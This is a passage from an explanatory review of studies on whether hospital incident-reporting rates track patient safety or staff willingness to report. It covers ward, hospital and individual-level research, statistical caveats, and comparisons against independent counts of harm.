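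The link between trust and reported errors also varied with the level of safety organizing. On wards where safety organizing was low (one standard deviation below average), the estimates imply that one standard deviation more trust went with about 38% more reported errors. On wards where it was high, the same increase in trust went with about 4% fewer. Vogus and Sutcliffe interpret this to mean that trusted managers strengthen the benefits of safety organizing. The pattern would also fit a reporting effect, since trust can lead staff to report more of their errors, which would add more reports on wards where errors are more common.

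They reject the idea that more reported errors indicate a better ward. If that were true, they argue, wards with many reports should also do well on other measures of safety, but nurse managers rated those wards lower for quality of care. This argument has some force, but the managers may well have known how many errors their wards had reported and rated them accordingly. In that case, the ratings aren't independent evidence.

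The incident reports are another weak point. Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier research in which reporting systems captured only 5% to 15% of medication errors. If that range applied to these hospitals, the average ward's 12 reports would represent 80 to 240 errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe therefore advise caution in treating their results as error rates and recommend checking them by direct observation.

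### Comparing medication errors with falls

Falls are harder to conceal than medication errors, because a nurse can give a late dose without anyone else knowing, but a patient found on the floor is hard to overlook. If a good climate mainly increases reporting, it should increase reports of medication errors more than reports of falls.

Vogus and Sutcliffe's *The Safety Organizing Scale* (2007) gives figures for both, using data on errors and falls from 94 wards in the same health system. The data come from the same period as those in their other paper, so this is not an independent replication. The table shows the estimated change in reports for a one-point increase on each seven-point scale, or for one more patient per nurse.

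| Increase in | Reported medication errors | Reported falls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organizing | 49% fewer | 47% fewer |
| Trust in manager | 22% more | 6% more (not significant) |
| Commitment to the ward | 15% more (not significant) | 60% more |
| Patients per nurse | 11% more | 18% more |

The nearly equal reductions in the first row suggest that safety organizing goes with less harm. If staff on these wards had only started reporting a smaller share of errors, reported falls should have dropped less than reported errors. The second row is what one would expect if trust encourages nurses to report errors they could have hidden, but the uncertainty ranges of its two figures overlap. The third row doesn't fit, because there is no obvious reason for nurses' commitment to their ward to affect reports of falls more than reports of errors.

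In the last row, wards where nurses had more patients reported more errors and more falls, even though nurses with more patients have less time to write reports. Heavier workloads apparently added more reports by causing incidents than they removed by limiting the time to write them, so the reports did contain some information about hazards.

However, falls may not be a clean comparison, because reports of them may also depend on the safety climate. Mark and colleagues found that wards with higher capacity but a poorer safety climate reported fewer medication errors, while wards with both higher capacity and a better climate reported more falls. The medication error result is close to Edmondson's, but the falls result is the opposite of what Vogus and Sutcliffe found for safety organizing.

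### Why the results differ

The source of the error data can't easily explain the disagreement. Vogus and Sutcliffe relied on incident reports. In Edmondson's study, good leadership was most strongly related to the errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports. A study based on incident reports alone should therefore, if anything, have found more reported errors on the better wards.

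A more plausible explanation is that the researchers measured different parts of a good safety culture. Habits such as a careful handover prevent errors, which mainly lowers the hazard rate in the reporting model, while trust in the manager makes staff more willing to admit errors, which mainly raises the propensity to report. Whether a well-run ward has more reports or fewer depends on which effect is larger.

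In *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety* (2012), Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues surveyed 54 nursing teams in Belgium and asked how many treatment errors had been reported to the head nurse. Teams that gave safety a higher priority had fewer reported errors, while teams with more psychological safety had more. Safety priority and psychological safety were both higher where the head nurse's actions matched what he or she said about safety, so Leroy and colleagues found that the same good leadership lowered the count through one and raised it through the other.

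Leroy and colleagues describe the conflict as a double bind for nurses. The same head nurse who insists that they follow safety protocols also asks them to report their own violations. Some nurses will decide it is safer to say nothing, particularly if the head nurse enforces protocols strictly and responds unpredictably to mistakes.

This is a reason for boards to be careful with a single culture score. If a survey mixes questions about careful work with questions about speaking up, wards' scores could correlate positively, negatively or hardly at all with the number of reports they file. The safety organizing scale itself is somewhat mixed, since two of its nine questions are about discussing mistakes.

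*Antecedents of Severe and Nonsevere Medication Errors* (Chang and Mark, 2009) used a much broader sample, with six months of data from 279 nursing units in 146 randomly selected American hospitals. Their later study, *Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors* (2010), also covered 279 units. Learning climate, meaning communication between the people providing care, was related to medication errors, but the relationship depended on staffing. Among units with a poor learning climate, those with a smaller share of registered nurses on their staff reported more errors.

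This comparison doesn't clearly support either side, because it covers only units with a poor climate and so can't show whether a poor climate itself raises or lowers the number of reports. It does suggest their reports still reflect some differences in danger. A board could reasonably treat a high count from a poorly led ward as a warning, even if it can't take a low count as reassurance.

### Smaller and more recent studies

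*Nurses' Attitudes Toward Safety and Reported Medication Errors* (Duthie, 2006) compared nursing units in one urban academic medical center. Units with a poor safety climate reported few medication errors but had more pressure ulcers, which are skin injuries from lying in one position for too long. This inversion would worry a board, because the wards with few reports did worse on a harm that nurses can find by examining the patient. Reported errors were also related to the number of new nurses, how ill the patients were, and the number of doses given, all of which could affect the real number of errors. The paper is only a conference abstract without coefficients, so it deserves less weight than the larger studies.

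*Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* (2021) covers 28 units with 468 medication errors in a year, an average of 17 per unit with a range from 0 to 75. Errors were more common where managers spent more time planning and evaluating activities such as process improvements. These managers may uncover more errors, or they may spend more time on improvements because their units have more errors. Patients were more satisfied with the results of their care on units with fewer errors, which is some evidence that the low counts were not due only to underreporting.

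Better leadership may not lead to more reports. *The Influence of Nursing Leadership Styles on Medication Safety*, a systematic review from February 2026, includes a survey of 144 American nurses by Farag and colleagues. They studied transformational leadership, in which managers try to inspire staff with a shared purpose. It directly made nurses less willing to report medication errors, perhaps because they didn't want to disappoint a manager they admired. But it also improved feedback about errors and made the response to them less punitive, which made nurses more willing to report. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving no significant overall effect. The survey measured willingness to report, not actual reports, so it can't show whether the number of reports changed.

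A bad climate may cause errors as well as hide them. In *Examining psychosocial risks and their impact on nurses' safety attitudes* (2025), nurses who faced more bullying were more likely to say that they had made a medication error, with about 2% higher odds for each additional point on the bullying measure. This comes from a survey of individual nurses rather than from incident reports, and a bullied nurse may be quicker to see an ordinary slip as a mistake. But if bullying also discourages reporting errors, it would raise hazards and lower the propensity to report together, as inversion requires.

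## Comparisons between whole hospitals

Regulators and boards usually compare whole hospitals rather than wards. When Howell and colleagues did their study, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, was already looking at individual hospitals' reporting rates. A major inquiry into failings at one hospital had expressed some disbelief that the NHS did not routinely use incident reports to compare hospitals. Reporting rates are useful for comparing hospitals' safety only if they correlate with something besides staff's willingness to report.

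### Reporting rates and staff surveys

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) analysed 18 months of reports from all acute hospitals in England, soon after the national reporting system began. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better results on the NHS Staff Survey's questions about safety culture and incident reporting. They also had better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims against hospitals.

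Reporting rates had no apparent association with hospital size, patients' average age or length of stay, or standardized mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients. More surprisingly, they were unrelated to data from other safety-related reporting systems. A hospital that was generally open, or generally dangerous, might have been expected to have high counts in those systems too.

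Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of the reports at hospitals with high reporting rates, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the hospital. Falls are hard to overlook, so hospitals probably report them fairly consistently. Suppose two hospitals each report 400 falls, but one files 1,000 reports in total and the other 1,600. Falls are then 40% of reports at the first and 25% at the second, and the second hospital's 600 extra reports are all about other kinds of incident. Hutchinson and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that high-reporting hospitals were reporting more of those other incidents. These hospitals could also have had more incidents such as medication errors, but the finding is consistent with their staff reporting things that staff elsewhere let pass.

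Howell and colleagues repeated the exercise with later data. They compared 2011 reporting rates at 148 trusts, excluding specialist hospitals, with other measures of each trust. The median rate was 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. They correlated the rates with nine questions from the NHS Staff Survey, which a median of 399 staff per trust had answered. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two were unrelated.

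| Staff survey question | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| It informs staff about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff get feedback about changes made after reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| I reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| The trust treats reports confidentially | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| It takes action to prevent further incidents | 0.13 | 0.11 |
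| I saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| The trust treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

The correlations are mostly in the direction that the Scottish booklet for board members suggests, but they are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the largest, 0.26, accounts for about 7% of the variation in trusts' reporting ranks, and the correlation of −0.18 with punishment accounts for about 3%. A trust picked from the half that encouraged reporting most would have a just under 60% chance of being in the top half for reporting, compared with 50% for a trust picked at random.

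With nine questions, some small p-values are also likely to occur by chance. A common correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006. Only the question about encouragement has a p-value clearly below that.

### Is the link circular?

The five questions with significant positive correlations are all about reporting or what happens after a report. A trust that runs a reporting campaign will probably receive more reports and have more staff who say that it encourages reporting. Both could happen without any change in how safely it treats patients, or even in how its managers otherwise behave. So reporting rates and "safety culture" are correlated partly because the "safety culture" questions also measure reporting.

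The correlations still suggest that the reporting rate contains some information about reporting propensity, which it would not if hospitals differed only because of hazards or chance. But they do not show that the reporting rate also reflects safety. Answers to the question about seeing an incident in the last month, which comes closest to measuring the hazard rate, were almost unrelated to the reporting rate.

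A better test would use survey questions that hardly mention incident reports. *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting* (Kaya, Ustebay and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with data from 109 English acute trusts between 2017 and 2021. It used 41 staff survey questions on subjects such as workload, bullying, recognition and teamwork. Only a few were about speaking up, for instance whether staff would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice. The researchers sorted the trusts' yearly reporting figures into low, medium and high groups of equal size, then tried fourteen statistical and machine-learning methods to predict the group from the survey answers.

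For incidents per 1,000 bed days, the best method was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It did slightly better, 58%, for the total number of incidents, but a total depends heavily on a hospital's size. Even these figures may be too high, because most trusts appear in the data five times, once for each year, and the researchers describe splitting the data at random. A flexible method could then learn what a trust looked like in one year and recognize it in another. Logistic regression, a simpler method less able to do this, was right only 43% of the time for the total.

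The directions of the associations were also hard to interpret. Several measures of harassment were associated with more reported incidents, possibly because staff report harassment as an incident, while others were associated with fewer. Kaya and colleagues also describe some answers as lowering reports at low-reporting trusts and raising them at high-reporting trusts. Part of that reversal may come from how they read their charts, which show how each answer changes the odds of a trust being placed in a given group. An answer that makes "low" less likely and "high" more likely is associated with higher reporting in both cases.

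A director can therefore infer a little about how much a hospital reports from its general working conditions, but much less than if reporting were a reliable sign of good culture. A good culture score also may not mean safer care. Kaya and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Groves that found no significant association between safety culture and patient outcomes.

### Press Ganey's much larger figure

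Press Ganey, an American company that sells surveys and incident-reporting software to hospitals, makes a far stronger claim. According to its *State of Healthcare Safety 2026* (2026), facilities that report at or above the expected rate are 9.1 times as likely to be in the top quarter on survey measures of collaboration between employees and managers on safety, 8.4 times for learning from mistakes, 8.3 times for teamwork within units and 8.2 times for the perceived quality of care.

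These differences would be very large. If half of the facilities reported at or above the expected rate, about 44% of them would have to be in the top quarter for learning from mistakes, compared with under 6% of the rest. If both measures followed a bell curve, this would require a correlation of about 0.7, which would account for roughly half of the variation. The strongest correlation in the English data accounts for 7%.

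American facilities may differ from English trusts in this way, and a well-made expected rate could remove noise that a crude rate leaves in. But Press Ganey doesn't explain how it calculates the expected rate, how many facilities fall below it, or whether it adjusted for the type of facility. If small clinics report little and also score differently from large hospitals on surveys, comparing the two could by itself produce a large ratio. Patients at high-reporting facilities also rated cleanliness more favorably, by a ratio of 2.5. Incident reporting is unlikely to improve cleanliness, so some broader difference between the facilities is probably involved.

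The company has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells the reporting platform on which it measures the expected rate. Elsewhere in the same publication, it is more cautious and advises executives that frequent reporting does not by itself show a mature system. The company has not published its method, so its eightfold ratios warrant an independent look at the data but are not enough for a board to treat high reporting as proof of a good culture.

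### Reporting rates and mortality

Hospitals that report more might have fewer unexpected deaths if reporting made care safer, or if it was more common where care was already safer. Howell and colleagues expected this pattern. They used the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which divides deaths up to 30 days after discharge by the number expected from patients' age, diagnosis and other illnesses. Its correlation with the reporting rate was −0.01. The correlation between the reporting rate and patients' overall ratings of their care was only slightly stronger, at 0.09.

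The null result for mortality is fairly precise. In a regression that also included staffing and other factors, a trust with 10% more deaths than expected had an estimated 0.05 fewer reports per 100 admissions than one with the expected number. The uncertainty range, from 0.35 fewer to 0.25 more, is small compared with the median of 5.87. Hutchinson and colleagues had also found no association and, according to Howell and colleagues, attributed this to low reporting in the system's early years. The association still did not appear after annual reports from acute hospitals passed one million. But staff were probably still reporting only a small share of harmful events, so low reporting remains a possible explanation.

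A bigger difficulty is that hospital mortality is a poor measure of preventable harm. Most patients who die in hospital would have died even with perfect care. If 4% of a hospital's deaths were avoidable, doubling the number of avoidable deaths would raise its mortality ratio by only 4%. For a hospital that expects 1,500 deaths a year, chance moves the total by about 2.6% in a typical year, and any error in adjusting for patients' illnesses adds to that.

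For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), trained doctors reviewed the records of patients who had died at 34 English trusts. They counted a death as avoidable if they thought the chance of avoiding it had been at least 50%. Howell and colleagues, citing this study, note that the share of avoidable deaths was only weakly associated with the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) and that few hospitals differed significantly from one another.

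A weak outcome measure can hide a real relationship. Suppose reporting rates correlated at 0.5 with preventable harm, and preventable harm correlated at 0.2 with the mortality ratio. If nothing else connected reporting with mortality, their correlation would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In a study of 148 hospitals, a correlation must be about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss this one.

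Most reports also concern events that a mortality ratio cannot measure. In the decade Howell and colleagues examined, about 70% of reported incidents caused no harm, and under 1% caused severe harm or death. A hospital could have twice as many minor medication errors as its neighbor and the same number of deaths.

The mortality result is therefore weak evidence against both the popular belief that high-reporting hospitals are safer and the popular belief that they are more dangerous. The reporting model also predicts this result if the propensity to report varies a lot between hospitals and tends to be lower where hazards are higher.

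### Claims, staffing and reports of harm

Litigation offers another outside measure, although patients sue for many reasons and most injured patients never do. The abstract of the paper by Howell and colleagues reports a significant negative association between claims per bed and incident reports, and its conclusion repeats that hospitals with more reports had fewer claims. The tables don't support this. The correlation between claims per bed and the overall reporting rate was −0.15 (p = 0.12). In the regression, the p-value was 0.49 and the uncertainty range included large effects in both directions.

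The significant result was that trusts with more claims reported more incidents that harmed a patient. Each additional claim per 100 beds was associated with about 0.09 more harm reports per 100 admissions (p = 0.01). This fits the usual reading of a dashboard, that more reports mean more risk. The paper describes this result as negative in one place and positive in another.

More harm could lead to both more reports and more claims, but Howell and colleagues suggest instead that staff write a report when they think a patient may sue, to have a record of what happened. If so, the number of claims reflects what staff choose to report more than how many patients they harm.

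Staffing gave a similar result. Trusts with more clinicians per bed (counted separately from nurses) had fewer reports of harm. A difference of 0.23 clinicians per bed, the range spanned by the middle half of trusts, went with about 0.4 fewer harm reports per 100 admissions, roughly a quarter of the typical rate. Howell and colleagues think better staffing may make care safer, which is plausible. If so, harm reports contain some information about hazards even when the overall reporting rate contains very little. But they tested many relationships, so this one could be due to chance. Doctors also file fewer reports than other staff, so a hospital with relatively more doctors might record less of its harm.

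Howell and colleagues conclude that "reporting rates should not be used to assess hospital safety". This is reasonable given their data, and it applies to low rates as much as to high ones. They would rather use the reports' written descriptions to find out why incidents happen, and have hospitals concentrate on a few tightly defined types of incident. Their study shows that reporting rates could not be validated against the measures English hospitals routinely collected, but those measures are too weak to show that the rates are useless.

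### Serious events in Saudi Arabia

*The relationships between patient safety culture and sentinel events among hospitals* (Binkheder, Alaska and colleagues, 2023) reaches a conclusion that appears to contradict the English studies. Sentinel events are the most serious incidents, which lead or could lead to catastrophic outcomes. The researchers matched sentinel events reported in 2020 with a national staff survey that used an Arabic and English version of the American SOPS questionnaire. Hospitals with better teamwork within units reported fewer events (a correlation of −0.30), as did those with better handoffs (−0.29) and more open communication (−0.23). Binkheder and colleagues take this as confirmation that a better culture goes with fewer sentinel events.

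However, the researchers counted events without dividing them by admissions or beds. Larger hospitals had more events, with a correlation of 0.44 between the number of beds and the number of events, and they also had lower teamwork scores (−0.40). Hospital size could therefore produce much of the relationship. The standard formula for a partial correlation, which estimates what would remain among hospitals of equal size, gives these results from the published figures:

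| Survey measure | Correlation with reported events | After allowing for beds |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork within units | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Handoffs and transitions | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Open communication | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Only the link with handoffs is still distinguishable from chance, though barely. Careful handoffs could well prevent serious incidents, as safety organizing seemed to do on American wards.

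The choice of hospitals is a more serious problem for anyone interested in suppressed reporting. The staff survey covered 366 hospitals, but the analysis included only the 89 that had reported at least one sentinel event. The other 277 presumably included both safe hospitals and hospitals that had events but didn't report them, which are the two groups a board would most want to tell apart.

Among the 89 hospitals, however, those where staff saw the response to error as less punitive had more reported events in a regression on all twelve survey measures together. Binkheder and colleagues suggest that staff there may be less afraid to report. As with the Belgian nursing teams, one part of a good culture was associated with fewer reports and another with more.

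### Surveys of individual staff

Many studies survey individual staff about both culture and reporting instead of using hospital totals. Some ask how often colleagues report a given kind of mistake, and others ask how many reports the respondent has filed. The two questions can give quite different results.

Azyabi, Karwowski and colleagues (2022) analysed 67,010 responses from AHRQ's 2018 database in *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in United States Hospitals*. Staff who rated their hospital's safety culture more highly also thought that events were reported more often. The sample is very large, but each person gave both ratings on the same form. Someone who feels positive about the hospital may rate everything highly, including how often colleagues report events, even though they never see those reports.

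*Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, a survey of hospital staff in Lebanon, measured both how often staff thought events were reported and how many events they had reported themselves. Higher scores for feedback about errors and for organizational learning were clearly associated with thinking that events were reported more often. Feedback was only weakly related to the number of events that respondents had reported themselves (an odds ratio of 1.17), and organizational learning, teamwork within units, supervisors' attitudes and open communication had no clear relationship with that number. Much of the link between culture and reporting in this survey therefore seems to be between staff's opinions of the culture and their opinions of how often events are reported.

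*Exploring the safety reporting culture among healthcare practitioners in Saudi hospitals* (Alkahf and Alonazi, 2024) used an even larger survey from 2022, with answers from 145,657 staff in 392 hospitals. About 48% had reported nothing in the past year, and another 25% had filed one or two reports. The correlation between a good response to error and the number of events reported was 0.69, which looks much stronger than anything in the English data.

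That correlation compares five bands of hospital size, using the average answers in each band, rather than 392 individual hospitals or 145,657 people. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and the p-value here was 0.20. Both averages fell as hospitals got larger, so any two things that differ between small and large hospitals would have produced a similar figure.

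Across 16 job groups, ratings of the response to error also had a correlation of 0.77 with how often staff thought mistakes were reported. Managers were near the top on both measures, and paramedics were at the bottom. Managers may work in a more forgiving climate, or they may have a rosier view of what happens on the wards. In either case, a board that asks managers how well reporting works will get a more favorable answer than it would from paramedics.

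Two surveys from 2026 found signs of the opposite relationship. Navarro-García, Luque-Oliveros and Morilla-Romero-De-La-Osa (2026), in *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, surveyed surgical staff at three Spanish university hospitals. About 29% of the 336 who replied had reported at least one incident in the past year. Staff who answered every question about organizational learning favorably had 0.39 times the odds of having reported an incident, compared with those who answered none favorably. Staff who file reports and see nothing change may come to think that their hospital doesn't learn, or staff who already think so may be more likely to notice and report problems.

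The result is fragile because the uncertainty range went up to 0.97, the researchers tested ten aspects of culture, and only a quarter of eligible staff replied. Adding all ten aspects to the analysis did not significantly improve its predictions of who had reported. Experience was a better predictor, with each additional year of work associated with about 3% higher odds of reporting. Navarro-García and colleagues conclude that low reporting does not necessarily mean a poor culture, nor high reporting a safer organization.

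*Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah* (Barnawi and Mohd Said, 2026) surveyed 400 nurses at four Saudi hospitals. Nurses who filed 21 or more reports in a year were the least likely to rate the safety culture highly. But there were only eight nurses in this group, and the paper compares every other group with it. The last column below shows the published odds ratios recalculated with nurses who filed no reports as the comparison group.

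| Reports in the past year | Nurses | Odds of a high culture rating, against 21 or more reports | Against no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 1–2 | 99 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 3–5 | 62 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 6–10 | 52 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 11–20 | 26 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 21 or more | 8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The other 392 nurses show no steady trend, and those with 11 to 20 reports were, if anything, the most positive. The published ranges are also very wide, with the figure of 5.6, for example, plausibly being anything from 1.1 to 28.6. Eight unhappy nurses who write a lot of reports are worth a manager's attention, but they are too few to show how reporting and culture are related.

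### Why individuals and hospitals can point in different directions

A negative relationship among individual staff would not contradict a positive one among hospitals. In each of two hypothetical hospitals, half the staff work in busy units and half in quiet ones, and the busy units have three times as many hazards. Staff in the open hospital report twice as large a share of hazards as staff in the silent one. In both hospitals, staff in busy units think less of the safety culture because they see more go wrong.

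| Staff | Reports per person per year | Rating of safety culture out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Open hospital, busy units | 6 | 70 |
| Open hospital, quiet units | 2 | 80 |
| Silent hospital, busy units | 3 | 45 |
| Silent hospital, quiet units | 1 | 55 |

Within each hospital, staff who report more rate the culture lower. But the open hospital averages 4 reports and a culture rating of 75, while the silent one averages 2 reports and a rating of 50, so the hospital with more reports has the better culture.

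A survey that pools everyone mixes the two relationships. For hospitals with equal numbers of staff,

covariance among all staff = covariance of hospital averages + average covariance within hospitals

The first term on the right is 12.5 and the second is −7.5. Their sum is 5, which corresponds to a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. If both hospitals had been equally open and equally well regarded, the first term would have been zero and only the negative relationship would have appeared in the survey.

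This could explain some of the mixed results. The Spanish survey drew 78% of its respondents from a single hospital, so it mostly compared colleagues, and the Jeddah survey covered only four hospitals. Both would mainly detect differences in how many incidents respondents see. The English studies compared well over a hundred trusts, so they could detect differences in how hospitals treat reporting.

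The correlation between safety culture and reporting could also be positive within hospitals and negative across them. Staff who trust their manager might report more than colleagues who don't, while more dangerous hospitals might have both more incidents to report and a worse culture. Averaging also removes the differences between individuals and can make a weak relationship look strong, as it probably did with the five size bands in Saudi Arabia.

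A board comparing departments therefore needs evidence about departments. It could compare each department's average survey answers with its reporting rate, if it has enough departments and enough replies from each. Even a hospital average may be too coarse, since Edmondson found large differences between wards. A correlation of 0.26 between trusts does not rule out a much stronger relationship between the wards inside them.

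## Reports checked against independent counts

An independent count directly measures how many reportable events a hospital had, whereas mortality ratios and staff surveys provide little information about this. Researchers can then check how many of the counted events staff reported and estimate reporting propensity, which they cannot do from the number of reports alone. If they do this at several sites, they can also see whether the sites with more reports had more harm or less.

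### How researchers count events

In a case-note review, clinicians read a sample of patients' records and judge whether something went wrong. Reading every record closely is slow, so most reviews have two stages. Nurses search each record for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors then examine only the records that contain one. A standard list of these signs is called a trigger tool. Researchers can also watch staff at work and note each error, or ask people in a confidential survey what happened to them, whether or not they reported it.

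Suppose reviewers examine 500 admissions at each of two hospitals and then look for a staff report about each event they found:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Events that reviewers found | 60 | 30 |
| Events among these that staff had reported | 9 | 12 |
| Estimated reporting propensity | 15% | 40% |
| Events per 1,000 admissions | 120 | 60 |
| Reported events per 1,000 admissions | 18 | 24 |

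Staff at Hospital B reported a third more events than staff at Hospital A, but Hospital B had half as many events, so a dashboard that treats more reports as worse would flag the safer hospital. The estimates are rough because the numbers are small. The true share of events that staff report could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26% at Hospital A and from 25% to 58% at Hospital B.

To estimate the share of events that staff report, researchers have to match individual reports to individual events. Dividing all reports by all events can give too high a figure, because staff also report things that reviewers would not count.

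### Case notes at one English hospital

In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (2007), Sari, Sheldon and colleagues checked 1,006 admissions from early 2004 at a large English hospital trust. Five nurses screened the notes against 18 criteria, and three doctors examined the records that met at least one. The researchers then looked up staff reports about the same patients.

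The two sources together contained 324 incidents. Of these, 270 appeared only in the case notes, 21 only in staff reports, and 33 in both. Staff had reported 54 of the 324, or 17%, which is close to Wachter's guess of one in five. But the total leaves out incidents that both sources missed. Staff had reported 33 of the 303 incidents in the notes, or 11%. If staff were as likely to report the incidents that reviewers missed as the ones reviewers found, the capture-recapture method gives about 496 incidents in all, and 11% is the better estimate of staff's propensity to report.

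Staff were much less likely to report an incident if it harmed a patient. They had reported 6 of the 136 harmful incidents, compared with 48 of the 188 that did no harm. A board that saw only the reports would have thought that incidents at this hospital were rarer and milder than they were.

This hospital reported more than most to the national system, but 10.9% of the admissions involved harm, almost the same as the 10.8% in an earlier British study with similar methods. Its level of harm therefore seems to have been ordinary despite its high reporting, though a single hospital can't show whether hospitals that report more also have more harm.

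The count depended partly on who reviewed the records. When a second nurse screened a sample of the records, the two nurses agreed on 84% of them, and pairs of doctors agreed on 90%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67 for the nurses and 0.76 for the doctors. Disagreement on this scale could noticeably change the number of incidents counted, but it could hardly make a hospital where staff report most incidents look like one where they report few.

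### Dutch and American hospitals

Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, made a similar check at 14 Dutch hospitals. They counted an injury from care only if it led to disability, death or a longer stay. Reviewers found 498 such injuries in 5,375 patient records, and staff had reported 10 of them, or 2%. Adding patients' complaints and legal claims raised the figure to 3.6%.

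The Dutch staff had filed 353 reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 concerned an injury that the reviewers had found. Staff may mostly have been reporting departures from procedure and near misses, which the review did not try to count. If so, the number of reports could be a fair guide to how often staff notice such events but a nearly useless guide to serious injuries.

The largest American checks come from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, used a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses had screened the patients' records with a trigger tool and other checks, and doctors had identified 302 harm events. The office then asked the hospitals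 whether their incident reporting systems contained each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of those, or 14%. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Hospital administrators thought staff had not reported 62% of all the events because they did not see them as reportable, for example when nobody had made an obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually report but had not reported this time. If the inspector general had counted only events that staff would recognize as reportable, the estimated propensity would have been about 36% instead of 14%. A low figure in such a study can therefore come largely from a difference in definitions. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of events that staff must report.

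The administrators did not cite fear as a reason staff did not report events, but frightened staff are unlikely to have told them they were afraid. HHS OIG notes that the 14% could be too low, because the office asked about events from two years earlier and the administrators may have missed some reports.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals gave information about 266 events. They had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the remaining 16%.

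The later study also counted events that hospitals had found in other ways, so the increase from 14% to 35% does not show that staff became more willing to report. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the share of Medicare patients who suffered harm at 27% in October 2008 and about a quarter in October 2018. A board that watched the total number of captured events could have seen it more than double over that decade while patients were about as safe as before.

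Both studies covered fewer than two events per hospital on average, so neither can show whether hospitals with more reports had more harm. The 2025 study found that teaching hospitals missed harm events more often than other hospitals, and the inspector general suggested that this might be because teaching hospitals provide more complex care. If complex care also causes more harm, the hospitals with the most harm would be capturing the smallest share of it. An inversion requires a pattern like this, but the comparison doesn't show that the pattern is strong enough to produce one.

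The findings about falls are also mixed. In the 2012 study, staff reported every patient fall in the sample, which supports the idea that falls are hard to overlook. But HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of the office's work, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital. The homes failed to report these falls, not necessarily individual workers, but a board still should not assume that its count of falls is complete.

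### Medication errors in Australian hospitals

The most direct test of inversion comes from two teaching hospitals in Sydney. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared incident reports with an audit of 3,291 patient records. The hospital with more incident reports had a lower error rate in the audit.

That is an inversion, but with only two hospitals it could easily be chance. If reports and errors were unrelated, the hospital with more reports would have fewer errors about half the time. The result does show that the hospital with more reports isn't always the more dangerous one.

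The audit also shows how such a reversal could happen. It found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported only about 15. When staff report so few errors, a small difference in the share they report can outweigh a large difference in the number of errors. If staff at one hospital report 0.1% of errors and staff at another report 0.2%, the second hospital will have more reports as long as it has more than half as many errors as the first.

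Westbrook and colleagues also checked the records for signs that staff had noticed each error. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues later did the same at two Australian children's hospitals in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*. With these checks, propensity can be divided into noticing an error and reporting it. The table covers the prescribing errors the researchers considered potentially serious.

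| | Westbrook and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially serious errors | 539 | 2,224 |
| Errors that staff noticed | 118 (22%) | 580 (26%) |
| Errors that staff reported | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Reported errors as a share of noticed errors | 6% | 4% |

Staff in both studies missed about three-quarters of the potentially serious errors, and Li and colleagues emphasize this as a cause of low reporting. But noticing more errors would have achieved little if staff still reported so few of those they noticed. At the Sydney hospitals, propensity would have been 6% if staff had noticed every serious error and still reported 6% of them, compared with 22% if they had reported every serious error they already noticed. Staff may leave errors unreported for reasons other than fear. For example, a pharmacist who corrects a wrong dose on a prescription may see that as an ordinary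 part of the job rather than an incident.

Staff at one of the two children's hospitals noticed prescribing errors more often than staff at the other, but the hospitals' reporting rates did not differ, so the rates did not show which hospital was better at catching errors.

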